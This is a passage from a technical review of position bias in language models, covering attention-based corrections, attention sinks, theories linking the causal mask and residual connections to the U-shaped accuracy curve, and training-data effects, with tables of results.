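The second document received the least attention but twice as much as the dummy did in its place, so it ends up with more than two thirds of the total. (The dummy's figures need not add up to one, because each comes from a separate run.)

When the gold document was in the middle of 20, the estimates ranked it in the top three 68 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for uncorrected attention and 15 per cent for random choice. Vicuna's attention weights therefore contained information about relevance that position had almost completely hidden.

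Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention weights while the model was answering, but only in the last 16 of its 32 layers, because changes to earlier layers could make the output unstable. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the correction, with 20 documents. SynthWiki is a set of questions about fictional people, which a model can't answer from memory, and Tulu-2-7B is another open model.

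| Questions | Model | Gold 1st | Gold 10th | Gold 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | Vicuna | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Google queries | Tulu | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| SynthWiki | Vicuna | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| SynthWiki | Tulu | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points when the gold document was in the middle. Across all runs, including those with 10 documents, accuracy fell only when Vicuna answered Google queries with the gold document first.

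However, the curves did not become flat. On SynthWiki, Vicuna gained slightly more at the end than in the middle, so the gap between its best and worst positions grew from 16.6 to 17.6 points. The method removes the positional part of attention and also concentrates attention on whichever documents look relevant, and the second change would help at any position. Testing each change separately would show how much of the gain comes from correcting for position.

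### Attention sinks

A large attention weight does not always mean that a model uses the text that receives it. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of weight but carry little meaning. The usual sink is the first token of the input, which receives the highest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of Llama and other common models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep a network from mixing its tokens' vectors until they become nearly identical. In one head, the first token's value vector was the shortest, so the head changes almost nothing when it puts most of its weight there. When they removed the start token from the input of Gemma 7B and then changed one word, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. In Llama 3.1 405B, about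 80 per cent of heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average.

A sink at the first token can't directly produce the left arm of the U in Hsieh and colleagues' measurements, because their prompt began with the question and the first document came after it. The sink may still have an indirect effect by reducing the attention weight left for the documents. Punctuation inside the documents can also act as a sink.

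Researchers can move or weaken attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a match between the key that the first position produces and a fixed bias in the heads' queries. Disrupting any part of this mechanism weakened or removed the sink, and transplanting the mechanism created a sink at another position. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4, have a built-in parameter to absorb spare attention weight. However, DeepSeek-V4's first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

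### Reordering documents to suit the model

A developer can also reorder the documents without changing the model's weights. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, describe the same U-shaped curve in attention over lists of documents or worked examples and find that the shallow layers play a large part in it. Their method measures a model's average attention at each position on a small set of inputs, then places the most relevant items where that model attends most. It improved results on ten models.

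Those gains depend on knowing which documents are relevant. With ordinary search results, Cuconasu and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar arrangement.

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, ranks documents by the model's attention to them. The model starts to answer, the program moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and the cycle repeats, usually five times. The method does not correct for position, but in Hsieh and colleagues' results it beat their correction in five of eight comparisons of average accuracy. For Tulu on SynthWiki with 20 documents, attention sorting scored 94.2 per cent and their correction scored 84.5 per cent.

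Repeated sorting is slow, so Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether correcting for position could make one pass enough. They estimated the positional curve from the input itself. Because almost all the documents are distractors, they set aside those with the most attention and treated the typical attention in each stretch of the input as the effect of position. They then subtracted this from each document's attention or divided by it. The inputs were SynthWiki questions with about 166 documents, or 28,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two models derived from Llama-2 7B.

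| Method | 32,000-token model | 64,000-token model |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction could help the first model only a little, because one uncorrected sort already put the gold document about one place from the end on average. For the second model, which strongly favours late text, the correction closed only 37 per cent of the gap between one sort and five.

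An automated research system designed and ran this study and wrote most of the paper, with human review. The system tuned the correction on the same questions used to report the results, which probably overstates the correction's benefit and so makes the negative result more convincing. But the study covers only two older-generation models and one set of questions.

Tang and colleagues did not measure why repetition helps. One plausible reason is that the effects of relevance and position do not simply add. If a document is so far from the end that the model barely distinguishes it from its neighbours, subtracting the positional curve leaves mostly noise. Moving the document even part of the way towards the end gives the next pass a clearer signal. The 72 per cent agreement in Hsieh and colleagues' second check also suggests that a document's rank depends partly on its position.

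### From layer to layer

An average over all layers can hide differences between them. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position contributes to next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used conductance, which gradually changes the input from blank to real text and adds up how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through each position's vector. A ten-word window slid along each text one word at a time, so every word appeared once at every position in the window.

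If position made no difference, the last two of the ten words would contribute 20 per cent. In the early layers they contributed 30 to 40 per cent, and their share rose with depth until the last word contributed nearly everything in the final layer. Primacy was weak overall and strongest in the early layers, where the first two words contributed more than 25 per cent in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo. Phi-2 showed little primacy at any depth. The profiles hardly changed between texts, even when the researchers scrambled the words (correlations above 0.99), so they depend more on the model than on the content.

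The rise in recency comes partly from the way it is measured. Because a transformer predicts from the last token's vector alone, no other vector can contribute in the final layer. By then, attention has carried information from earlier words into the last token's vector, so a high share for the last position doesn't mean the model has ignored those words.

The primacy result may be more useful. If the preference for the opening arises mainly in early layers, a correction that starts halfway up the network, as Hsieh and colleagues' does, comes after much of the preference has taken effect. Yi and colleagues' emphasis on shallow layers is consistent with this. However, findings from ten words of ordinary prose may not carry over to a prompt with twenty documents and a question.

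### What changing attention proves about the cause

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that attention affects the curve. The method learns how a passage's keys change when the question makes the passage relevant, then strengthens that component of the keys in passages the user chooses. In tests with 30 passages and Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, strengthening it in roughly the 5th to 25th passages made accuracy peak in the middle instead of at the ends. A milder setting, which changed 41 or 48 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 288 key-value heads, made the curve nearly flat without much loss of accuracy at the ends.

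Changing the keys can affect the answer only through attention, so accuracy at a position does depend on attention. But this doesn't establish that a positional preference in attention caused the original dip, because extra weight on the gold document should help regardless of why the model missed it. Strengthening all 30 passages sometimes made the dip slightly deeper, because the ends gained more than the middle. PASTA, an older method that edits the attention weights directly, generally lowered accuracy whether the researchers applied it to the middle or to everything. More attention is therefore not always better, and the way the weights change matters.

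Hsieh and colleagues' dummy document is better evidence of a positional preference, because the same text receives different amounts of attention in different places. They acknowledge that they have not shown what causes the preference, and name the training texts, the architecture and the optimisation process as possible causes. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) attributes it to the structure of the network before any training.

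### Attention curves at different lengths

None of these studies shows the attention curve changing from a U to a rising line as inputs grow. Veseli and colleagues found that change in accuracy but did not measure attention. Hsieh and colleagues plotted attention only for 20 documents. Tang and colleagues used a single input length, which filled about 88 per cent of one model's context window and 44 per cent of the other's, but the models also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

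The closest such measurement is in the layer study, which found a deeper dip in the middle with windows of 50 words than with windows of ten. But it measured contributions to the next word, and both windows are very short. Barbero and colleagues found stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, but that is an effect of training length, not input length. They also cite a proof that attention cannot stay sharply focused once inputs grow far beyond the training length. Spreading the weights more evenly would weaken every preference, but the proof does not establish whether the opening or the end would lose more.

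Hsieh and colleagues' dummy document could show whether attention explains why accuracy at the start falls as a model's window fills. Researchers could move the document through inputs that fill between 6 and 100 per cent of the window, the range in Veseli and colleagues' experiment, and plot the attention it receives at each position for each input length. If attention near the start fell as the window filled while attention near the end held steady, it could account for the change in accuracy. If the attention curve kept its U shape, the fall in accuracy would need another explanation.

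## The position curve of an untrained network

Hsieh and colleagues showed that the same text receives more attention at some positions in the input than at others, but they could not explain why. One possible cause is the network's architecture, which is set before training and is the same for every input. The causal mask gives information at the start of an input more paths to the output than information near the end.

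### Paths from each token to the output

Wu and colleagues describe the stack of layers as a set of paths by which a token's information can reach the last token's final vector, which the model uses to make its prediction. With four tokens and two layers, the first token has four paths, because its information can be at any of the four positions after the first layer. The second token has three paths, the third has two and the fourth has one. With three layers, the numbers are 10, 6, 3 and 1. In general, a token x places before the end has C(t + x, x) paths through t + 1 layers, where C is the binomial coefficient.

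The weight of a path is the product of the attention weights along it, and a token's influence is the sum over its paths. Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 per cent and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. This happens because the first token can draw only on itself, while every later token draws on it in every layer, since softmax never reduces a weight to zero. Wu and colleagues think the same process produces attention sinks.

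The proof leaves out residual connections and the parts of a layer that process each token separately. The theorem explains only the left side of the U, the bias toward the start of the input, although MIT News, in *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), described the work as discovering the root cause of position bias.

Positional encodings have the opposite effect. Under ALiBi, the attention weight in a single layer falls by a constant factor with each token of distance, while the number of paths grows with distance. Wu and colleagues show that the product of the two is largest about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens before the end, where t is the number of layers and m is ALiBi's penalty per token. With the penalty of 0.8 in their experiments, the peak is 4 tokens from the end in a 6-layer network and 19 in a 24-layer one. RoPE's decay is much weaker. If only the slowest-turning parts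 of each vector (about 1/10,000 of a radian per token) matter, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the weight by roughly one per cent.

They tested this on small networks that received eight items, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label of a ninth item that matched one of the eight. In training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. In the test, the same item appeared in two positions, and the researchers counted each position as correct in turn. For one version of the task, the table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was when the correct position was the first rather than the last.

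| Positional encoding | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9.9 | +10.8 | +11.3 |
| RoPE | +1.7 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
| Decay as in ALiBi | −9.3 | +1.8 | +4.8 |

More layers strengthened the preference for the opening under all three encodings, and the decay reduced it the most, as the theory implies. The networks had one attention head per layer and read only 17 tokens, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about language models.

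Rahimi and colleagues measured primacy layer by layer and found that it was strongest in the early layers. This is consistent with the role of depth, because a vector in an early layer still has most of the attention steps ahead of it and so, by the path argument, should have the most primacy. They also found that content words had more primacy than function words such as "the", which an account based on position alone cannot explain.

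### Adding the residual connection

Attention alone gives a curve that favours the start of the input, but trained models often use the end well too. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Two later theories attribute it to residual connections, which let part of the signal bypass attention.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth*, by Borun Chowdhury, gives the simpler theory. Before training, a network's queries and keys are random, so all attention scores are close to zero and softmax gives every visible token about the same weight. Token 1 therefore gets all its information from itself, token 2 gets about half from each of the first two tokens, and so on.

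In an input of four tokens, the fourth token's vector after one layer is an average of all four tokens, so each has a share of 0.25. In the second layer, the fourth token averages the four vectors produced by the first layer. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52. Token 2 is absent from the first vector, so its share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.27.

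If half of the signal skips attention in each layer, a quarter skips it in both layers and belongs entirely to token 4. Half goes through attention once and spreads evenly over the four tokens. The remaining quarter goes through attention twice and spreads as in the calculation above. Token 4's share is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.39.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
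|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half passed straight through | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The bottom row is high at both ends, although the network has learned nothing and has no positional encoding.

For long inputs, Chowdhury replaces the token's number by its relative position x, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and derives a formula for the density of influence in a network of H layers:

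ρ(x) = (1 − α)ᴴ δ(1 − x) + Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

Here α is the share of the signal that comes from attention in each layer, and r, which runs from 1 to H, is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention. The first term is a spike at the last token (δ is zero everywhere else) and represents the signal that never goes through attention. In the other terms, paths with one attention step spread evenly over the input. Paths with two follow ln(1/x), which is 1.39 a quarter of the way through the input, 0.69 halfway and 0.29 at three quarters. Paths with more steps lean further towards the start.

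The shape depends heavily on α. The table gives the percentage of influence that the formula assigns to parts of the input in a 24-layer network. If influence were spread evenly, each tenth of the input would have 10 per cent.

| α | First tenth | Middle tenth | Last tenth without the final token | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.6 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 29.2 |
| 0.10 | 42.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
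| 0.25 | 89.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 99.9 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

With the half-and-half mix that gave the four-token example its U, a 24-layer network gives almost the same result as Wu and colleagues found, because a signal must skip attention at all 24 layers to reach the output untouched. A noticeable spike remains only if each layer adds little to what it receives. Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks factorially with depth, but this holds only for attention alone. With residual connections and a small α, the evenly spread paths keep the middle at about half of its proportional share.

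### Qwen2 before and after training

Chowdhury compared the formula with Qwen2-0.5B, an open 24-layer model, using random weights. Chowdhury measured influence as how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the input at each of 2,048 positions. The formula's curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured curve and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 from it. The rank correlation is weaker evidence, since any two steadily falling curves would have a high one. The Wasserstein distance also reflects how much influence each position has, although α is a fitted parameter.

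Removing RoPE from the untrained model made almost no difference (the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.99). A random vector is equally likely to point in any direction before and after RoPE rotates it, so the scores stay random and attention stays about even. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, also had the U-shaped curve.

Chowdhury's experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that work on flattening positional encodings, including RoPE extensions and ALiBi, misunderstands where the weak middle comes from. The experiment shows that RoPE has no effect while queries and keys are random, but training makes them match, and the angle between them then matters. The argument fails for ALiBi even before training, because ALiBi's penalty depends only on distance and already makes attention uneven.

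The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, measured on 200 texts from the Natural Questions collection, kept the general shape. Training deepened the valley, raising the ratio of highest to lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000, and added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury built inputs from 300-token excerpts of different documents, the peaks appeared where the excerpts joined, so the trained model responds to changes of content as well as to position.

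Training also widened the spike at the right end of the curve. Chowdhury describes it as "smeared" backwards over the last 10 to 15 per cent of tokens, roughly 200 to 300 tokens here, and suggests that the model learns this to take in the question at the end of a prompt. But these inputs were documents cut off at 2,048 tokens, with no closing question. A simpler explanation is that nearby words help to predict the next word in almost any text, so a trained model has reason to use the last several sentences and not just one token.

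Chowdhury argues that training leaves the valley in place because a position with little influence on the output also receives a weak training signal, and so learns slowly. In a further test, 100 training steps on 50 documents made the middle weaker relative to the end, but this is a tiny amount of training. Chowdhury also does not account for the fact that a language model in training predicts the next token at every position, so a token in the middle of a text is near the end of the input for hundreds of those predictions. A model still gets a weaker signal for using text far back in its input.

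### Where the low point falls

In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls from the first token to the second-to-last and rises only at the final token. Its U is therefore lowest just before the end, whereas the U in the question-answering tests is lowest in the middle.

The difference matters when the input is a set of documents. For twenty documents of equal length, the formula with 24 layers and α = 0.1 gives these percentages of influence, apart from the final token's 8 per cent.

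| Place of the document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of influence (%) | 31.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Under the formula, the last document does worst, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did clearly better with the gold document there than in 10th place. The spike at the final token cannot help any document, because that token belongs to the question or the instructions. At most, the formula may describe the left arm of the U-shaped curve in these tests.

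Results from Wu and colleagues' small networks fit this reading. In the same version of the task, they added residual connections and trained networks of 2, 6 and 10 layers. With 6 or 10 layers, accuracy was 0.7 to 4.2 points higher for the middle position than for the last, whichever positional encoding they used. The final token is the query, so boosting it would not boost the last labelled item either. In their main version of the task, the deep network with RoPE did show a U.

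Influence measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly at a given position. Chowdhury acknowledges that this differs from accuracy. A small change to the first word might shift the probability of every next word without helping the model find a fact on the second page. Finding that fact depends on a match between the question's queries and the passage's keys, which the formula leaves out by design. An untrained network can't answer questions, so its curve can show a tendency that training starts from, but not how well any model uses a document.

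### Mixing weights measured in trained models

The other theory drops the fixed α. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimate for each layer how much attention contributes relative to the signal passing straight through, and multiply the layers together. Their estimate for one layer is

λ = (‖new‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖old‖) / (2‖new‖)

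where the bars stand for the length of a vector, "old" is what enters the layer, "update" is what attention adds and "new" is their sum. If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds one of length 3 at a right angle to it, the new vector has length 10.4 and λ is about 0.16.

They prove that the causal mask tends to move influence towards the start as layers accumulate, while a stronger residual connection and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens each tend to move it towards the end. They do not prove that the result must be a U. One of their counterexamples, a three-token network that satisfies their assumptions, gives the middle token 84 per cent of the influence. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, likewise conclude that neither the mask nor the residual connection alone forces a U.

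The theory fits trained models well when it uses the measured mix. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the calculated curves with measured influence in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three text collections and inputs of 256 tokens. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix and 0.09 for the measured mix. Since attention alone puts nearly all the influence on the first token, a distance of 0.62 means that the measured influence lies on average about three fifths of the way through the input. Overall, influence in these models is weighted towards the end, even where their curves have a peak at the start.

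It is debatable how much of this fit comes from the wiring. Chowdhury calls the argument partly circular, because the mixing weights come from trained networks. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate the weights without using the measured influence, which answers the narrower charge that they fitted the curve. For the ALiBi models, they also set all the content scores to zero, leaving only the mask, the distance penalty and the mix. They could not do this for RoPE, which acts only through the content scores, so the RoPE curves include attention patterns learned in training. The fit also depends on how they define the mix. An alternative formula, based only on the lengths of the two vectors, gave an average distance of 0.24 on one collection, compared with 0.10 for the formula they chose.

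The best evidence that the mix itself matters is an experiment that multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six trained models. The theory predicts that weaker attention will move influence from the first tokens to the last ones, and that stronger attention will do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, though four were small enough to be due to chance. The theory predicted the sizes of the changes less accurately. In BLOOM-7B, an open model with ALiBi, it predicted that weaker attention would add 8.4 percentage points to the last 26 positions' share of the influence, but the measured increase was 2.3 points.

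Herasimchyk and colleagues object that Chowdhury's curve has a single-token spike where trained models have a broad rise. Both theories can be right about the networks they describe. An untrained network with RoPE has the spike. A broad rise needs attention that favours nearby tokens, which ALiBi builds in from the start and a network with RoPE learns in training.

### The same curve at every length

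Chowdhury's formula depends on the relative position x but not on the number of tokens, so it gives the same curve for an input of 2,000 tokens as for one of 200,000. The one exception is the final token, which keeps its share as its neighbours' shares shrink, so the spike stands out more in longer inputs but still covers a single token. The formula by itself cannot produce a change from lead bias to a U as inputs grow, or the loss of primacy that Veseli and colleagues found as the window filled.

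Wu and colleagues' formulas depend on distance in tokens, so in principle they could explain the observed change. For RoPE with 24 layers and a slowest rotation of 1/10,000 of a radian per token, influence would peak about 34,000 tokens before the end. In a shorter input, the first token would have the most influence, while in a longer one the opening would begin to lose it. The observed change goes in the same direction, but the numbers don't match. Their theorem only covers inputs up to about 31,000 tokens at this rotation and leaves some constants open. More importantly, Llama-3-70B already did best with late text and worst with early text at about 8,000 tokens, where the formula still gives the opening the most influence.

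Herasimchyk and colleagues measure their mixing weights on actual inputs, so the weights could change with length. When they repeated their test with 2,048 tokens, the measured curves still peaked at both ends, though the peaks varied in height. Their calculation was still the closest of the three for every model, but for three of the five ALiBi models the half-and-half mix was nearly as close, with distances of 0.15 to 0.20 against 0.14 to 0.16 for theirs. Both test lengths are short compared with the windows in which Veseli and colleagues saw the curve change.

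### Training data that overrides the mask

Wu and colleagues also trained their small two-layer networks on sequences in which the answer always appeared in particular positions, so the bias from the architecture can be compared with the bias from the training data.

When the answer was always in the middle, a network with the causal mask and no positional encoding still preferred the first position to the middle by 23 points. A network with RoPE instead preferred the middle to both the first and last positions by about 54 points. The mask therefore biases the network strongly towards the start when it has no other information about order, but a network with a positional encoding can learn the opposite preference from its data.

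The U-shaped curve here depended on training data in which the answer was always first or last. The causal mask made the U deeper, especially on the left. In the version of the task with results for all the combinations, the network with RoPE and the causal mask had a bias of 22 points toward the first place over the middle and 19 points toward the last place over the middle. Without the mask, both biases were only about 5 points. With the mask but no positional encoding, the only bias was toward the first place, at 6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that natural language may have a similar effect, because writers often put important information at the beginning or the end, but they did not test this on real text.

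## Training small models on recall tasks

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), unlike Wu and colleagues, produced a U-shaped curve without requiring more recall from the opening than from the middle. They propose that the curve emerges as a model adapts to training that requires it to recall information from anywhere in the input and also to recall the most recent information.

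### Lists of 64 words

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B, which have about 0.12, 0.77 and 1.2 billion parameters. All three started from random weights, so they had learned nothing from ordinary text. The training set was 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model has to output the whole list in any order. In the running span task, a marker after the list gives a number from 1 to 7, and the model has to output that many words from the end of the list. The combined task requires both.

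The table shows how often, on average, each task asks for a given word, if all seven numbers are equally likely.

| Task | Words 1 to 57 | 58th | 61st | 64th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running span | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Combined | 1 | 1.14 | 1.57 | 2 |

After training on free recall, all three models recalled nearly every word, so they did not use the opening of the list better than the middle. They did tend to start at the beginning and continue in order, which Salvatore and colleagues call primacy. This preference in output order is surprising because the training answers gave the words in random order. It may also be slight. If a model always outputs its most probable word, a tiny advantage for the list's first word is enough to make the model start with it almost every time.

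Training on the running span task produced recency, meaning better recall of words nearer the end of the list. The U-shaped curve appeared after training on the combined task, when the two GPT-2 models had to recall the whole list and were more accurate at both ends than in the middle. Llama's accuracy stayed almost perfect, but it now started recalling from either end of the list.

The right arm of this U matches the extra demand on the last seven words, but nothing in the table matches the left arm, since the task tests the 1st word exactly as often as the 30th. Salvatore and colleagues describe the U as an optimal adaptation, which seems too strong because the task rewards recalling every word, and Llama could do so. The GPT-2 models' curve looks more like the result of limited capacity or too little training.

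In a second set of runs, closer to next-word prediction, the models saw a list of 64 random symbols, then a few consecutive symbols from the list, and had to fill in the ones that followed. Accuracy was near its ceiling whether the questions came equally from all parts of the list or mostly from the end. When each list came with one question of each kind, the GPT-2 models again showed a clear U-shaped accuracy curve, and Llama showed a much shallower one.

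### Architecture and attention sinks

To find what causes the left arm of the curve, the researchers trained two other kinds of network on free recall, a recurrent network and T5. The recurrent network, which reads the list one word at a time and updates an internal state, recalled the beginning almost perfectly and usually started with the first word. T5 is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder reads the list without a causal mask. Its curve was flat, and it was about equally likely to start with any word. The researchers conclude that primacy requires both a uniform demand for recall across the list and a network that reads in one direction.

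Two networks are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they differ in much more than reading direction. Other results don't fit it well. The state-space models that Behera and colleagues tested also read in one direction, but they showed no primacy. BART has an unmasked encoder like T5's, but its summaries had a strong position bias.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested the role of attention sinks. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average, then disrupted the layers that contained such heads. Free recall got worse across the whole list, most of all at the first word. Running span did not change significantly. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve entirely and became less accurate throughout, while Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning. In GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention at other positions reduced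 accuracy only for nearby words.

This suggests the sink helps the network recall the whole list, not just its opening. But disrupting entire layers also removes whatever else those layers do. Running span needs only the last seven words, so the network might still perform it with almost any layer disrupted.

### The parallel with human memory

Salvatore and colleagues draw on psychologists who see primacy and recency as sensible responses to what people need to remember. Recent information is more likely to be needed again, and human forgetting roughly follows the rate at which things recur in news articles, emails and social media posts. A theoretical analysis found that favouring the beginning is the best strategy for someone who has to recall a whole list. On this view, the U-shaped curve in both people and models would come from the demands of the task and the limits of the system, though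 people and models have different limits.

The experiments show that a U-shaped curve can arise without natural text and without any extra demand on the opening. They do not show whether ordinary training makes the same two demands, or in what proportion. Because every list had 64 items, they also do not show how the curve changes with length.

Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is mixed. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) found primacy in every pretrained model tested but recency in only some of them. Recency also differed between two versions of Pythia. These results fit the idea that primacy comes from the architecture and recency from training, but Llama-2 7B showed almost no primacy in Liu and colleagues' tests. Llama's shallow U in the list experiments agrees with the results for large models, such as the nearly uniform English accuracy that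 Li and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V4.

### Where the important text is

If training shapes the curve, its effect at a given length should depend on where the useful text is in training documents of that length. Collections built for search systems give some idea of where that is. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that rank long documents by relevance in *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*. On standard collections, none beat a version of itself that read only the first 512 tokens by more than 5 per cent on average. This is probably because relevant passages cluster early, which the researchers found in four collections of long documents and six of shorter ones.

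An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), reports where relevant passages start in MS MARCO, a collection of web pages with questions from the Bing search engine. About 86 per cent start in the first 477 tokens and 9 per cent in the next 477. The pages average 1,400 tokens, so an even spread would put about a third in the first 477.

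Hofstätter and colleagues (2020) report in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* that human annotators found much the same pattern in a sample of web documents. They attribute it partly to how people write and partly to the broad questions, which an introduction often answers. Answers to narrower questions might appear further down.

Ranking models learn lead bias from their training data. Boytsov and colleagues built a collection in which no relevant passage starts before token 512, and scored models by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right document. Random order scores 0.052. MOSAIC, which can read long inputs, scored 0.120 after training on MS MARCO. Further training on 50,000 questions from the new collection raised its score to 0.397, so the model could use late passages but had not learned to do so from MS MARCO.

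*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used news texts averaging about 600 tokens as raw material. If most of the texts that language models train on are similarly short and put the important part first, lead bias should dominate at these lengths, as it did in older news summarisers.

On longer inputs, lead bias may persist or reverse, depending on how the model locates the opening. If it attends to the first tokens, lead bias should persist at any length. If it attends to tokens about 600 back from the end, these would fall in the last tenth of a 6,000-token input, and lead bias would become recency bias. Veseli and colleagues found a similar shift, and they too suggested short training texts as a possible cause.

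An and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, which predicts a U-shaped curve. They suggest that models learn to favor the end of the input because next-word prediction mostly rewards attention to nearby words, and the start because instruction training puts an influential system message there.

### Changing positions in the training data

The most direct evidence that the position of answers in training documents matters comes from dense retrievers, models that turn questions and documents into vectors and match them by similarity. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight pretrained models on about 41,000 questions each. In separate runs, the answers were all in the first, middle or last third of the document, or spread evenly. The table gives nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten results, for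 a decoder and an encoder on two different tests.

| Model | Answers in training | Test answer near the start | Test answer near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (decoder) | First third | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (decoder) | Last third | 0.415 | 0.702 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | First third | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | Last third | 0.475 | 0.743 |

All eight models took on the position bias of their training data, although before training the decoders leaned slightly towards the end and the encoders slightly towards the start. Training with answers spread evenly across positions reduced the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 56 to 87 per cent compared with the worst of the skewed versions, which overstates the benefit over a typical model.

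A preference for the opening also raised average scores on standard tests. Across three collections, models trained on early answers averaged 0.393, while those trained on evenly spread answers averaged 0.345. The models trained on early answers scored higher on the two collections whose evidence is mostly early, but lower on the third.

Distractors can teach a position bias too, even if the answer appears equally often in every place. Ma and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. For the ideal reader of a set of documents, the probability r(j) that the answer is in document j satisfies

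log r(j) = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀,ⱼ(xⱼ)] + c

Here π(j) is how often the answer was at place j in training, F₁ is the probability that an answer document looks like xⱼ, F₀,ⱼ is the probability that a distractor at place j looks like it, and c is the same for every place. The most convincing distractors come first in search results. Suppose 80 per cent of answer documents look relevant, compared with 40 per cent of distractors in first place and 10 per cent of those in last place. For a document that looks relevant, the ratio F₁/F₀,ⱼ is then 2 in first place and 8 in last, so the ideal reader trusts the same document four times as much when it comes last.

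Their tests on Vicuna-7B were consistent with this. Before further training, the model scored 62.8 per cent with the gold document first of 20 documents and 63.5 with it last. After training with distractors in search order, the scores were 53.3 and 67.5. After training with shuffled distractors, they were 62.2 and 65.3.

### Remedies that change the training

Several groups have tried to train away position bias, and their results are a further test of the explanation. An and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on more than a million questions about 128-token segments placed at random in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

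*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own answers. Its method, Pos2Distill, records the model's answer when the gold document comes first, the position where the model does best, and trains the model to give the same answer when the document is elsewhere. A second loss term protects accuracy when the document comes first. Ma and colleagues instead record the model's answer when it sees only the gold document, and train it to give the same answer when 19 shuffled distractors are added.

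The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst positions.

| Remedy | Model | Test | Before | After | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Lookups in 32,000 tokens | 56.2 | 13.9 | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 20 documents | 11.1 | 4.8 | 57% |
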